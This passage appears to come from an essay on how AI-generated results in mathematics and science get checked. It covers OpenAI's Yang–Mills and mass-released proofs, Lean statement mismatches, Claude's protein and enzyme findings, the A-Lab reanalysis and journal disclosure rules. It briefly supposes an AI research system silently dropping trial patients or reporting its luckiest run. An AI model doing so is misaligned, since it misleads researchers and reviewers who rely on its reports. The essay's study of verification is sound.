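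### The committee on OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof

A better-known group of experts reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists had relied on it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI approached five experts, including the Nobel laureate David Gross, before it released the material. The written proof was 1,147 pages long, according to Lausson (2026) in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*.

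The committee focused on the formal statement. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In an update on 3 November, they said they were comparing the definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean version with the written one.

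The experts found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem would be too weak, for example, if it showed only that some theory obeys the general rules of quantum physics and relativity. Physicists already had well-defined theories in four dimensions that obey those rules but whose particles never interact. Lean would accept a proof of such a theorem, but nobody would learn anything about the strong force from it.

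The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. So the original claim was right, but the evidence for it became much better because experts had examined the statement. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction depends on.

The committee withheld the proof during its review. Other mathematicians objected, with some reason, since nobody else could look for errors in the meantime. On 9 November the committee announced that it was putting the proof on GitHub, though part was still missing (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*). On 25 November it released everything else it had, labelled as unassessed and with a list of known problems. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, but they now say that the physics community should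 set the policy and that, until it does, they won't delay releases.

Even when the theorem is the right one, an expert may have to explain what it means in practice. Suppose an AI system proves in Lean that a quantum computer could solve certain problems about lattices (high-dimensional grids) in quasi-polynomial time. Some encryption methods depend on such problems being hard. Quasi-polynomial time is far faster than exponential time, but slower than the polynomial time that computer scientists usually regard as efficient.

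A theorem of this kind describes how the work grows as the problem gets bigger, which isn't enough for a bank to decide whether to worry. Suppose the new algorithm takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps. At *n* = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10³⁰¹ for an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps. The new algorithm is vastly faster but still far too slow to use. A real system's safety also depends on whether it uses the kind of lattice in the theorem, which a cryptographer would have to check against the system's design.

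### Reviewing 722 manuscripts

Five leading experts can't spend a month checking each result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the computing for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If two referees each spent a week on every problem, reviewing the release would take 744 weeks of expert work, or about 16 years for one person, allowing for holidays.

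Many mathematicians found the release overwhelming, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises The Verge's interviews with more than three dozen mathematicians. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, was studying 16 of the problems and said that understanding and verifying the work was a huge task (董, 2026, *OpenAI称其模型可攻克数学难题引学界质疑*).

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a single wrong sign, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that 14 more had needed repairs by 10 October, and that repairs are normal at the frontier of mathematics. The quick withdrawals are a point in favour of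 publishing everything, but they also show that one error can affect several papers. Experts could use their time better by starting with the papers that others depend on.

None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean version. OpenAI said that it had formalised 300 of its top-line results, about 42%, so experts still had to read the proofs of the rest. An AI checker may help them decide which proofs to read first. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a checker that reported nontrivial mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it examined, each of which claimed to solve a central problem. If those mistakes are real, far more papers need work than the three that were withdrawn. But papers on central problems may not be typical, and a nontrivial mistake can still be easy to repair.

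A Lean file also doesn't always cover the result in the paper's title. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, counted 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code. In about 38 of them, or 13%, the code didn't even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers claims to prove an algebra conjecture about a quantity called multiplicity, which has been open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is impressive but isn't the conjecture.

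An expert can often compare the two statements quickly. The Xena post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. This version is false in Lean, where natural numbers start at 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, but a mathematician who knows Lean should see the problem immediately.

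Other statements take far more work to check. In October the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To understand the formal theorem, a reader has to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI. As of 12 November, the mathematician who writes the Xena blog had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions on the list. According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. Most mistakes in such a list would make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove, but a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove could go undetected.

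### When reviewers disagree or use AI themselves

Experts can also give different verdicts on the same proof. *First Proof* is a test in which AI systems attempt research problems and specialists referee the results. In its second round, four systems had 24 hours for ten problems, and two or three referees read each submission. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reproduces some of the referees' recommendations. On a problem in computability theory, referees split between "flawless" and minor corrections for three of the systems, and both referees of the fourth rejected its proof. The split hardly matters, since a submission that needs minor corrections still passes.

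The two reviews of OpenAI's eighth result are harder to reconcile. Under the First Proof rules, minor revisions count as a pass and major revisions as a failure. Sienicki and Sienicki sensibly refuse to average the two recommendations. A reader needs to know which steps the stricter reviewer couldn't follow. Someone can then fill in those steps, which may resolve the disagreement.

Experts increasingly use AI for their reviews, partly because there is so much to read. Schwartz had GPT and Gemini go through Claude's calculations before he did. Sienicki and Sienicki used AI to help organise, write and check their audit. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a paper on peer review and machine-checked proof, made more use of AI. Claude agents helped with the literature search, drafting and checking, and other language models reviewed the drafts, though the author takes responsibility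 for the argument and any errors.

Taking responsibility gives an author a reason to be careful, but readers still don't know what she checked herself. If an expert repeats a model's verdict under her own name, readers may count it as human confirmation even though it can miss the same errors as any other AI check. Sienicki and Sienicki propose that each review be labeled as written by a person alone, written by a person with AI help, or an AI analysis that a person checked and then adopted. They leave past reviews unclassified when they can't establish which label applies.

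Relying on Lean can lead to the same double counting. Henry Yuen responded to OpenAI's sixth result soon after it came out, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. Few people were better qualified to judge it, since he had proved a weaker version in 2016 and still counted the full problem among his favourites. OpenAI's team had sent him the write-up, but he had been too busy to read it. He presumed that the proof was correct and mentioned that there was supposedly a Lean version. His presumption was reasonable and he was open about its basis, but anyone who listed Lean and Yuen as two confirmations would be counting Lean twice.

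## Independent experiments

An experiment can confirm a result without relying on Lean, a second model, or a referee's trust in either. It can also fail for reasons outside the computation.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports lab tests of small proteins that two Claude models designed to bind to 15 target proteins. Many drugs work by binding to proteins in this way. The models chose where on each target the new protein should attach, ran specialist design software, improved the designs over several rounds, and screened them by computer for those most likely to bind. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested 1,320 of the proteins, and 354 (27%) bound.

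That is a strong result, since the typical success rate is 10% to 15% and 27% of Claude's designs succeeded. But the other 966 had passed the same screening, and anyone who reran it would have picked them again. The software's model of protein folding may have been wrong for some of them. For others, the target in the test tube may have had a different shape from the one in the database, or the new protein may have clumped together before it could bind to anything. None of Claude's 90 designs for MBP, a bacterial protein, succeeded. Anthropic attributes this to MBP being flexible and having a smooth surface with little to grip.

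### How much one positive result is worth

Experiments make mistakes too. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 compounds that might slow the growth of a cancer cell, and 10% of them really do. A laboratory runs each through an assay, a standard test that measures the effect. The assay detects a real effect 80% of the time (its power) and reports an effect that isn't there 5% of the time. It will pass 80 of the 100 compounds that work and 45 of the 900 that don't, so the chance that a compound with a positive result really works is

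80 / (80 + 45) = 64%.

Suppose a second laboratory tests those 125 compounds with a different assay that has the same error rates, but whose errors are independent of the first assay's. The second assay passes 64 of the 80 compounds that work and about 2 of the 45 that don't, so the chance that a passing compound works rises to 97%.

But the second laboratory might use the same assay. Many assays measure light, and some compounds glow by themselves. If this glow caused 40 of the 45 false positives, those 40 will pass again. Even if all 80 working compounds also pass again and the other 5 false positives fail, a compound that passes both tests has only a 67% chance of working (80 / 120).

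| Share of hypotheses that are right | After one positive result | After an independent second one | After a second one with the same flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 15% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% | 67% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | 95% |

The first row may be the most relevant to AI. Cornelio and colleagues warn that models now produce so many hypotheses that they could hinder science unless there are reliable ways to verify them. A system that proposes thousands of hypotheses will probably produce many unlikely ones, and most of those that pass one test will be wrong.

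In the blood-pressure trial, 5 of the 8 points would have happened with dummy pills, and a repeat could easily share this flaw. A second hospital could recruit a hundred new patients in the same way, give them all the drug, and again find a fall of 8 points. The result would have been replicated, but the drug would still be responsible for only 3 of those points.

To find that out, the hospital needs a group on dummy pills and many more patients. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, a trial needs about 390 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. About 55 in each group would be enough to detect an 8-point difference.

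### Why it matters who runs the test

An independent experiment is a physical test by people who did not produce the claim and do not depend on those who did. The people who proposed a hypothesis usually test it first, and they have good reason to hope it is right. They may throw out a batch with a disappointing result because the cells looked unhealthy, but keep an equally unhealthy batch that gave the result they wanted.

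The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which published its main results in 2021, independently repeated 50 experiments from 23 well-known papers. Where the original experiment had reported a positive effect, the typical effect in the repeat was 85% smaller. The organisers had planned to repeat 193 experiments, and for every one they had to ask the original authors for details missing from the paper.

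Outside laboratories can still repeat a mistake if they use the same flawed materials. For decades, researchers in many countries studied breast cancer in a cell line called MDA-MB-435. Genetic tests later matched the cells to a melanoma, a skin cancer. A careful laboratory that repeated an experiment with the same cells would have confirmed the result, even though they were not breast cancer cells.

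The firms that tested Claude's proteins are fairly close to fully independent. Adaptyv sells laboratory testing, so it has some interest in pleasing its customers, but whether a protein binds to its target is a yes-or-no result. Adaptyv was also running public design competitions with some of the same targets. In one, 3.7% of the human entries bound to a protein called RBX1, compared with 40% of the designs from one Claude model. Adaptyv and Anthropic have released the protein sequences and test data, so another laboratory can make the same proteins and check the results.

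The assay detected no binding in any of the 90 designs for MBP, which suggests that it rarely gives false positives. If it wrongly reported binding 5% of the time, 90 designs that don't bind would produce four or five false hits on average, and the chance of none would be 0.95⁹⁰, or 1%. The false positive rate on MBP was therefore probably below about 3%. If the rate was similar on the other targets, more than 300 of the 354 reported binders are real. Other targets may be stickier, though. Anthropic dropped a sixteenth target from its results because the protein clumped together and stuck to things indiscriminately. It also says it still intends to confirm the hit rates with further tests.

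### Claude's enzyme system

Binding is easy to define and quick to measure, unlike the biological finding that Anthropic announced in September 2026. Biologists still disagree about the finding's significance.

The finding concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that bacteria often use to defend themselves against viruses. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. Anthropic gave its agents one instruction, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, across 949 sessions, with one agent carrying out each task and a second reviewing it. They found about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and sent 19 reports to Anthropic's scientists.

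The winning report came from a side investigation. An agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, in a virus that infects bacteria, when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene, and a row of 3 to 21 repeats. In the company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that each repeat is about 200 DNA letters long.

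Biologists notice a row of repeats because of CRISPR, a bacterial defence that they have turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, the cell copies the DNA between the repeats into short RNAs, which guide a cutting protein to matching DNA. ART lacks the genes for CRISPR's usual proteins, but Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) calls the pattern "reminiscent of CRISPR". According to the announcement, only a handful of known systems share ART's features, and all of them are programmable.

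Anthropic's scientists then did some laboratory work, and it supports a good deal less than the comparison with CRISPR might suggest.

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The repeats and the partner gene lie next to the enzyme's gene | DNA sequences that other biologists can inspect |
| The repeats are a source of short RNAs | Anthropic's laboratory tests; in published data on one virus, these RNAs were up to 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection |
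| The enzyme is active | Not yet shown |
| The enzyme works on these RNAs | Not yet shown |
| The RNAs guide the enzyme to a target | A suggestion, based on similar systems |

According to 张's *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (2026), further experiments have to establish what the short RNAs target, what the partner protein does, and how the whole system is regulated. The same article reports that Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, reviewed the material and called it an exciting example of AI agents contributing to discovery in biology. Everyone who wrote the preprint works for Anthropic, and ABC Color's *Anthropic presenta un nuevo sistema enzimático descubierto con ayuda de su IA* (2026) noted that independent scientists had not yet reviewed the finding.

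The best-known objection came from the biologist Lucas Harrington, in a post that the head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Harrington argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does.

The history of CRISPR mostly supports him. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987, but nobody demonstrated what they were for until 2007, when a team at the food company Danisco added a piece of a virus's DNA between the repeats of a yogurt bacterium. The bacterium became resistant to that virus, and when the team removed the piece, the resistance disappeared. Nobody has published an experiment like this for ART. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena*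 describes the sort of evidence that would help, from a team that designed a new enzyme with AI and showed that it binds and cuts DNA.

Still, researchers could only ask what the repeats did after someone noticed them in 1987. MIT Technology Review declined to call Anthropic's result a discovery but accepted that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few is legitimate scientific work. Claude took a day to find a pattern worth investigating. Experiments can't settle whether to call that a discovery, because the question is about what the word means.

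### The biologist who says he found it first

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already found the system but had not yet made its findings public. According to *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado sus* (Martínez Ron, 2026), he says that he described it in 2022 and shared the data with Claude. His team calls the systems "jumbotrons" because they occur in giant viruses.

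Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026) reports Mestre's case in more detail. He says that the overlap goes beyond similar proteins to the same genes in the same viruses. He had discussed unpublished work with Claude, and extensions gave it access to parts of his research files, including a Google Drive and Slack messages. He says he can't tell whether Claude drew on any of this. He also objects to the word "autonomous" because Anthropic set a narrow problem and experts had already prepared the data. Even if Claude found the system independently, he would call the work AI-assisted science.

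Anthropic denies that it learned from his conversations. Its preprint provides some evidence about how the finding arose, because the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA and recognising the repeats there. Yoon and colleagues also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it hard to argue that Claude merely recited something it had read, but it is weaker evidence against a subtler influence, such as Claude having learned that this type of virus was a good place to look. Settling that would require searching the training data, which only Anthropic can do.

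The dispute affects the strength of the evidence as well as the credit. The two findings support each other only if Mestre's team and Claude separately found the same genes in the same viruses. If Claude got the idea from Mestre, their agreement adds no evidence. In either case, anyone can examine the DNA sequences, and an experiment on what the enzyme does would give the same result whoever noticed it first.

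### The robot laboratory that misread its crystals

For ART, the crucial experiments are missing. Even when a laboratory does the experiment, it can misread the result. In late 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. It had set out to make 58, all crystals that computers had predicted should be stable.

The robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces, ground up the product and aimed X-rays at it. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, which produces a pattern of peaks. Software compared the sample's pattern with the pattern expected for the target compound, and the A-Lab counted a success if the target made up more than half of the sample.

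In 2024, the chemists Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and their colleagues published a reanalysis of the X-ray patterns, arguing that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The automatic reading of the patterns was unreliable, and they also found a second problem that they thought affected about two thirds of the claimed successes.

We can picture a crystal as a chessboard with a metal atom on every square, half tantalum and half chromium. In the predicted crystal, the two metals alternate. In a hot furnace, however, similar atoms often swap places, so the real crystal may have them scattered at random. Both crystals have the same chemical formula and nearly the same spacing, so most of their X-ray peaks coincide. The ordered version repeats only every two squares, which adds some extra peaks, usually weak. If those peaks are missing from the measurement, the laboratory has made the random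 version. In many of the A-Lab's cases, chemists already knew the random version.

Like the measurement, the prediction did not account for atoms being randomly mixed in the crystal. The usual calculations give each atom a fixed place because random mixtures take a lot of computation. The computer therefore predicted an ordered crystal, and the software reported a match even though the furnace had produced a disordered one.

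Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley team, accepted that a human could analyse the patterns better, but defended the project as a demonstration that a laboratory could make predicted compounds by itself. The essayist Uzwyshyn sees the argument that followed as science working as it should, which is fair up to a point. The critics needed only the published X-ray patterns and a good knowledge of crystals, and did not have to repeat the syntheses, so open data worked very well here. But rerunning the A-Lab's own software on those patterns would have produced the same successes.

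MatterGen, a Microsoft system that generates crystals with requested properties, had a similar result. When Microsoft published the system in January 2025, it reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had made one of the generated materials, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. The requested bulk modulus (a measure of how hard a material is to compress) was 200 gigapascals. The laboratory measured 169, about 15% lower, which is decent for a first attempt.

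Microsoft acknowledged that the two metals were intermixed in the real sample. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that this made the sample the same as a compound reported in 1972, and that this compound had been in MatterGen's training data. His argument does not affect the measurement of 169. But if he is right, the measurement shows that the system can retrieve a known material with roughly the right stiffness, which is much less impressive than inventing one.

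AI models can make mistakes of this kind when they read instruments themselves. In a second test from its August report, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from a contract laboratory's analysis of a compound. Claude suspected that four peaks came from hydrogen atoms attached to nitrogen or oxygen, and proposed adding heavy water, which makes such peaks shrink or vanish. The laboratory had already done this. Given the results, Claude first reported that all four peaks had disappeared, then checked its work and found that only two had. Its final reading agreed with the laboratory's, and it put the compound's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

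### AI-proposed treatments in the laboratory

AI systems also propose explanations for diseases and drugs that might treat them. In one of the better-known tests, Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, asked Google's AI co-scientist for drugs against liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. The co-scientist is a group of language-model agents that generate hypotheses and criticise one another's. It suggested three classes of drug that change which genes are active, and Peltz picked two other candidates himself.

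Peltz's laboratory tested all five suggestions on tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown from stem cells, after triggering scarring in the tissue with a chemical signal. Two of the AI's three suggestions reduced the scarring, but neither of Peltz's two did.

This is encouraging for the drugs, but weak evidence that the AI chooses better than Peltz. If the two successes had fallen at random among the five candidates, both would have been among the AI's choices 30% of the time. The idea was also not entirely new. One of the successful drug classes blocks enzymes called histone deacetylases, and researchers had reported in 1999 that such a drug restrained the scar-forming cells of rat livers. Peltz's laboratory is outside Google, but Google staff co-authored the paper.

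Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, went further by interpreting the results and proposing the next experiment. It worked on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping the cells behind the retina clear away debris, and named ten drugs to try. FutureHouse's researchers tested them on cells in a dish and found that one, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased the cells' uptake of debris. Robin then proposed similar drugs, and one of them, ripasudil, worked even better. Doctors in Japan were already using ripasudil for glaucoma.

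The experiment supports the treatment idea more strongly than the reasoning behind it. In a follow-up that Robin suggested, the ROCK blocker also increased the activity of ABCA1, a gene that helps cells pump out fats. That might be how the drug works, or the gene might respond to the drug without affecting the uptake of debris. A laboratory could find out by disabling ABCA1 and giving the drug again. If uptake still rose, the drug would still work, but the ABCA1 explanation would be wrong.

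Experiments on cells in a dish can't establish whether ripasudil helps patients, because the cells have no immune system and the disease takes years to develop. The same caution applies to Claude's proteins. Anthropic says tight binding is only the first step towards a drug, and small proteins of this type are not a standard form of medicine.

In a third case, the experiment came first. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread among different species of bacteria. They concluded that the pieces travel in shells made from viral parts and pick up tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different hosts. Before the team published this, Penadés asked Google's co-scientist how the pieces spread, and within two days it ranked the same explanation first.

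The laboratory results already existed and the AI couldn't have read them, but New Scientist reported in 2025 that the team had given the system one of the team's own papers, from 2023, which described these pieces of DNA taking tails from viruses. Penadés said that the parts of the answer had already been published and that the system had put them together. So the experiments show that the hypothesis is right, but how original the AI's contribution was depends on what it had read. Roughly the same is true of Mestre and the enzyme.

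Readers can't tell from these positive results how many other ideas failed. Selectively reporting experiments does the same damage as selectively reporting analyses, and it is more tempting because a failed experiment costs more than a failed analysis. Anthropic's protein report sets a good example. It gives the number of designs tested and describes the targets that went badly, including one on which the more capable of the two models failed and the other succeeded. It also says in a footnote that it left out the sixteenth target, so readers who would count that target as a failure can change 14 out of 15 to 14 out of 16.

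### When nobody can run the experiment

Some claims can't practically be tested by experiment. Suppose an AI system concludes from medical records that the blood-pressure drug causes liver failure in one patient in 100,000. A trial would need about 300,000 patients on the drug for a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and one case could be a coincidence. Other experiments would be possible but unethical, such as randomly assigning teenagers to smoke for thirty years.

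Researchers still established that smoking causes lung cancer, by combining studies with different weaknesses. Some asked patients with and without cancer about their past smoking, which relies on memory. Others recorded people's smoking first and then tracked who fell ill, which avoids relying on memory but can't rule out that smokers differ in other ways. Animal experiments don't have that weakness, but their results may not apply to people. A mistake that could explain one of these results usually wouldn't explain the others. For the liver claim, a checker could look for the same pattern in another country's records, or see whether patients' livers recovered when they stopped taking the drug. Reanalyzing the original records would be much less useful, because any gaps in them would remain.

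Researchers in fields such as climate science can't run experiments on the whole planet, but they can make a prediction and compare it with later measurements. Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in June 1991 and threw millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere. Early in 1992, James Hansen's group at NASA published a forecast from its climate model that the world would cool by about half a degree Celsius, with the largest effect late that year, and then recover. Measurements over the next few years largely agreed. They tested the model because the forecast could have been wrong, and nobody could have adjusted the model to fit temperatures that hadn't been measured yet.

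If an AI system "predicts" the Pinatubo cooling today, the result proves very little, because the temperatures are in thousands of documents it may have learned from. Its developers could test it better by publishing a dated forecast for the next large eruption, although that eruption may not come for years.

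## Rules on what must be published with an AI result

A developer that publishes a dated forecast before an eruption gives outsiders a fair chance to prove its system wrong, but nobody can make it do so. The developer also decides whether to release the prompts, failed runs and training data. Mathematicians, journals and AI companies are now arguing about how much of this the producer of a result should publish, and whether the producer must show that the result holds or can leave others to look for faults.

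### Who should do the checking

Publishing a result at once lets everyone start looking for mistakes. The wrong sign in three of OpenAI's October manuscripts was found within a day of their release, whereas for weeks only a small committee could look for mistakes in the Yang–Mills proof. Delay also wastes the time of people still working on a problem that a company has privately solved.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, adds a longer-term argument in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He writes that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, so a formally verified machine proof gives them more to build on even if nobody has interpreted it yet. This is a good argument for results with a Lean proof of the right statement, but most of OpenAI's October results came without one.

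The main argument on the other side is about cost. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect the cost of generating a hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of testing one in the physical world stays high. More AI-generated ideas would then "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench". They also work at Google DeepMind, and they want everyone in the chain to be paid for their time. In mathematics the backlog falls to referees, who are usually unpaid.

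Suppose a company has 100 new proofs, and an expert needs 10 hours to check each one. Checking them all before release takes 1,000 hours. If the company skips this, readers might spend a combined 200 hours on each wrong proof before somebody finds the fault, so ten wrong proofs would take up 2,000 hours of their time. Checking first saves time overall only if more than 5% of the proofs are wrong. But the company would have to pay for the checking, while readers would volunteer their time, so it has a reason to skip the check even when skipping it wastes time overall.

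The case for putting a duty on producers is strongest for information that only they have. Anyone can compile a Lean file as well as the company can, and an outsider's check is worth more because it is independent, but outsiders can't count the attempts that the company threw away.

### The Leiden Declaration and the Fields medallists' letter

Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) set out the most detailed rules for mathematicians in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. They wrote it after a conference in the Netherlands. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

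Under the declaration, authors should include a section disclosing the software and computing they used, give precise references, and supply a formal proof "where feasible and appropriate". The human authors alone are responsible for the correctness of the work and for its citations, whatever a model contributed. Referees who use AI should say how they used it.

The declaration also suggests stricter conditions that societies and journals could impose on results from automated tools. These include a person's description of the central arguments, cross-checks between theory and computation, and outside review before submission. The declaration accepts press releases and blog posts as a supplement to peer review but not as a replacement. Jim Portegies, who convened the working group, gave Scientific American an example of the problem. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof model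 had solved three hard competition problems, but its methods took more than a year to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

These rules do not bind companies. Alper and colleagues acknowledge that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions and can only call on collaborations with industry to meet the same standards as everyone else.

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists published an open letter, which one of them posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They complain that AI companies rush to announce solutions, which leaves no time to write the work up properly, isolate the new methods, or cite earlier work. They want companies and mathematicians to address the problem urgently, but they don't propose a rule, such as a minimum delay or a list of documents to publish.

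M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, found this unsatisfying. He points out in Proofs and Prompts that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they produce, and says the medallists missed a chance to push for change. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees with the medallists about the rush but finds it ironic that they released their own letter without time for wider consultation.

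A more important disagreement is about what a published proof is for. The medallists call problem-solving a tool for reaching the real goal, understanding. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, replies that for many mathematicians, himself included, understanding is largely a means of solving problems. (OpenAI has given him early access to some models but, he says, has never paid him.) A Lean proof of the right statement is enough to show that a theorem is true, but a reader who wants to understand the theorem also needs a clear explanation, and writing one can take far longer than finding the proof.

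### What OpenAI has offered

OpenAI calls its October manuscripts raw research data, which leaves much of the remaining work to other people, because readers don't expect raw data to come with an interpretation. The company has tried to organise that work, though. The outside "shepherds" of the groups studying its three discoveries of 26 October recommended three different release strategies.

This is better than leaving strangers to find and sort the papers themselves. But the company calls the approach an experiment and says its release process is still changing, so a reader can't count on the same treatment for the next result. OpenAI's *Our new blog for science*, published in November, promises to share practical methods, including how to check the work and where a method falls short. If the company keeps that promise, the information on where methods fall short may be more useful, because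 producers seldom publicize it.

### What arXiv, Nature and Science require

arXiv, the server where mathematicians and physicists post papers before peer review, has required authors since 2023 to report significant use of text-generating AI. It doesn't allow an AI system as an author, and it holds every human author responsible for the whole paper. It doesn't require code or a formal proof. In October 2025 its computer science section went further for two kinds of article. It stopped accepting reviews and position papers unless they had already passed peer review elsewhere, because AI had made them so quick to write. That put the burden on the author, though only for papers that rarely contain new results.

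*Nature* set out its rules in a 2023 editorial, which Eigner and colleagues cite as an example of what journals already demand. Authors must document their use of language models and can't list a model as an author. *Nature* also expects them to make their data and code available. For life-science papers, they must state on a form which data they excluded and whether they corrected for multiple comparisons. An honest answer would reveal the forty missing patients in the blood-pressure trial. But if the AI system dropped those patients by itself, the author may not know they are missing.

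*Science* has a similar policy on data and code and also asks for the full prompts and the AI tool's version. The climate paper credited to Grok would not have met that requirement.

### The checklist for research agents

Ding and colleagues propose a checklist for AI systems that do research. Each entry lists something the producer should disclose, the failure it guards against, and the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept. They worry about weak comparisons, runs that nobody can reproduce, invented citations, and results picked afterwards from many attempts.

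They developed the checklist from their survey of AI research systems, in which they focused on six things a reviewer can inspect. Each would have a different use in the blood-pressure trial.

| What the producer discloses | What a reviewer could learn about the trial |
|---|---|
| Code | That one line drops the forty patients who stopped early |
| Random seeds | Nothing, since a plain average involves no chance |
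| Traces | When the system added that line, and what it gave as the reason |
| Selection policy | How the system chose this analysis, and from how many |
| Method of checking novelty | Whether anyone looked for earlier trials of the same drug |
| Points where people intervened | Whether a researcher told the system to leave those patients out |

The selection policy is the most valuable addition to ordinary code sharing, because the other files can be complete and correct even when the reported result is the luckiest of twenty runs. It is also the hardest entry to check. A company that writes "we ran one analysis" may be wrong or lying, and a reviewer would need a record of every run to find out.

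Keeping such records is feasible. Ding and colleagues describe Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast genes in the 2000s and belonged to a line of systems that logged their hypotheses and where they came from in machine-readable form. But disclosure is no substitute for a test. Of the nine systems in their survey that ran a closed loop of experiments by themselves, only one used an outside check that Ding and colleagues counted as validated, and it was built before language models. The other eight could meet every disclosure requirement on a checklist even if the only support for their results was their own reruns or their makers' word.

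### Four human decisions and five verdicts

Eigner and colleagues ask for a different record, showing how a person decided whether each check addressed the claim. Their procedure reserves four decisions, labelled H1 to H4, for people. Suppose the researcher in charge of the blood-pressure trial applies the procedure to the sentence in her AI system's draft that reports a 12-point fall "in patients who received the drug".

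At H1, before any tool runs, she states the claim, the conditions for accepting it, and any interpretation that must not be left to the software. She copies the sentence and allows an error of half a point. She doesn't notice that "received the drug" is vague.

The software detects both readings and has to test each one instead of guessing, because one could be true while the other is false. Python and R both give 8 points for all hundred patients and 12 for the sixty who took the full course.

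At H2 she reviews the readings. She meant everyone who took the drug, so the relevant number is 8.

An auditor, which may be another AI model, then compares the original script with her claim. It finds that the script covers only patients who completed the course and records this as a "deviation". The deviation is critical because the script establishes a different claim from hers, so the audit stops until she decides how to proceed (H3). She can order a faithful retry, accept the mismatch with a label, approve a new version of the claim, or stop with a negative verdict. She orders a retry on all hundred patients, which gives 8, so the claim of 12 fails.

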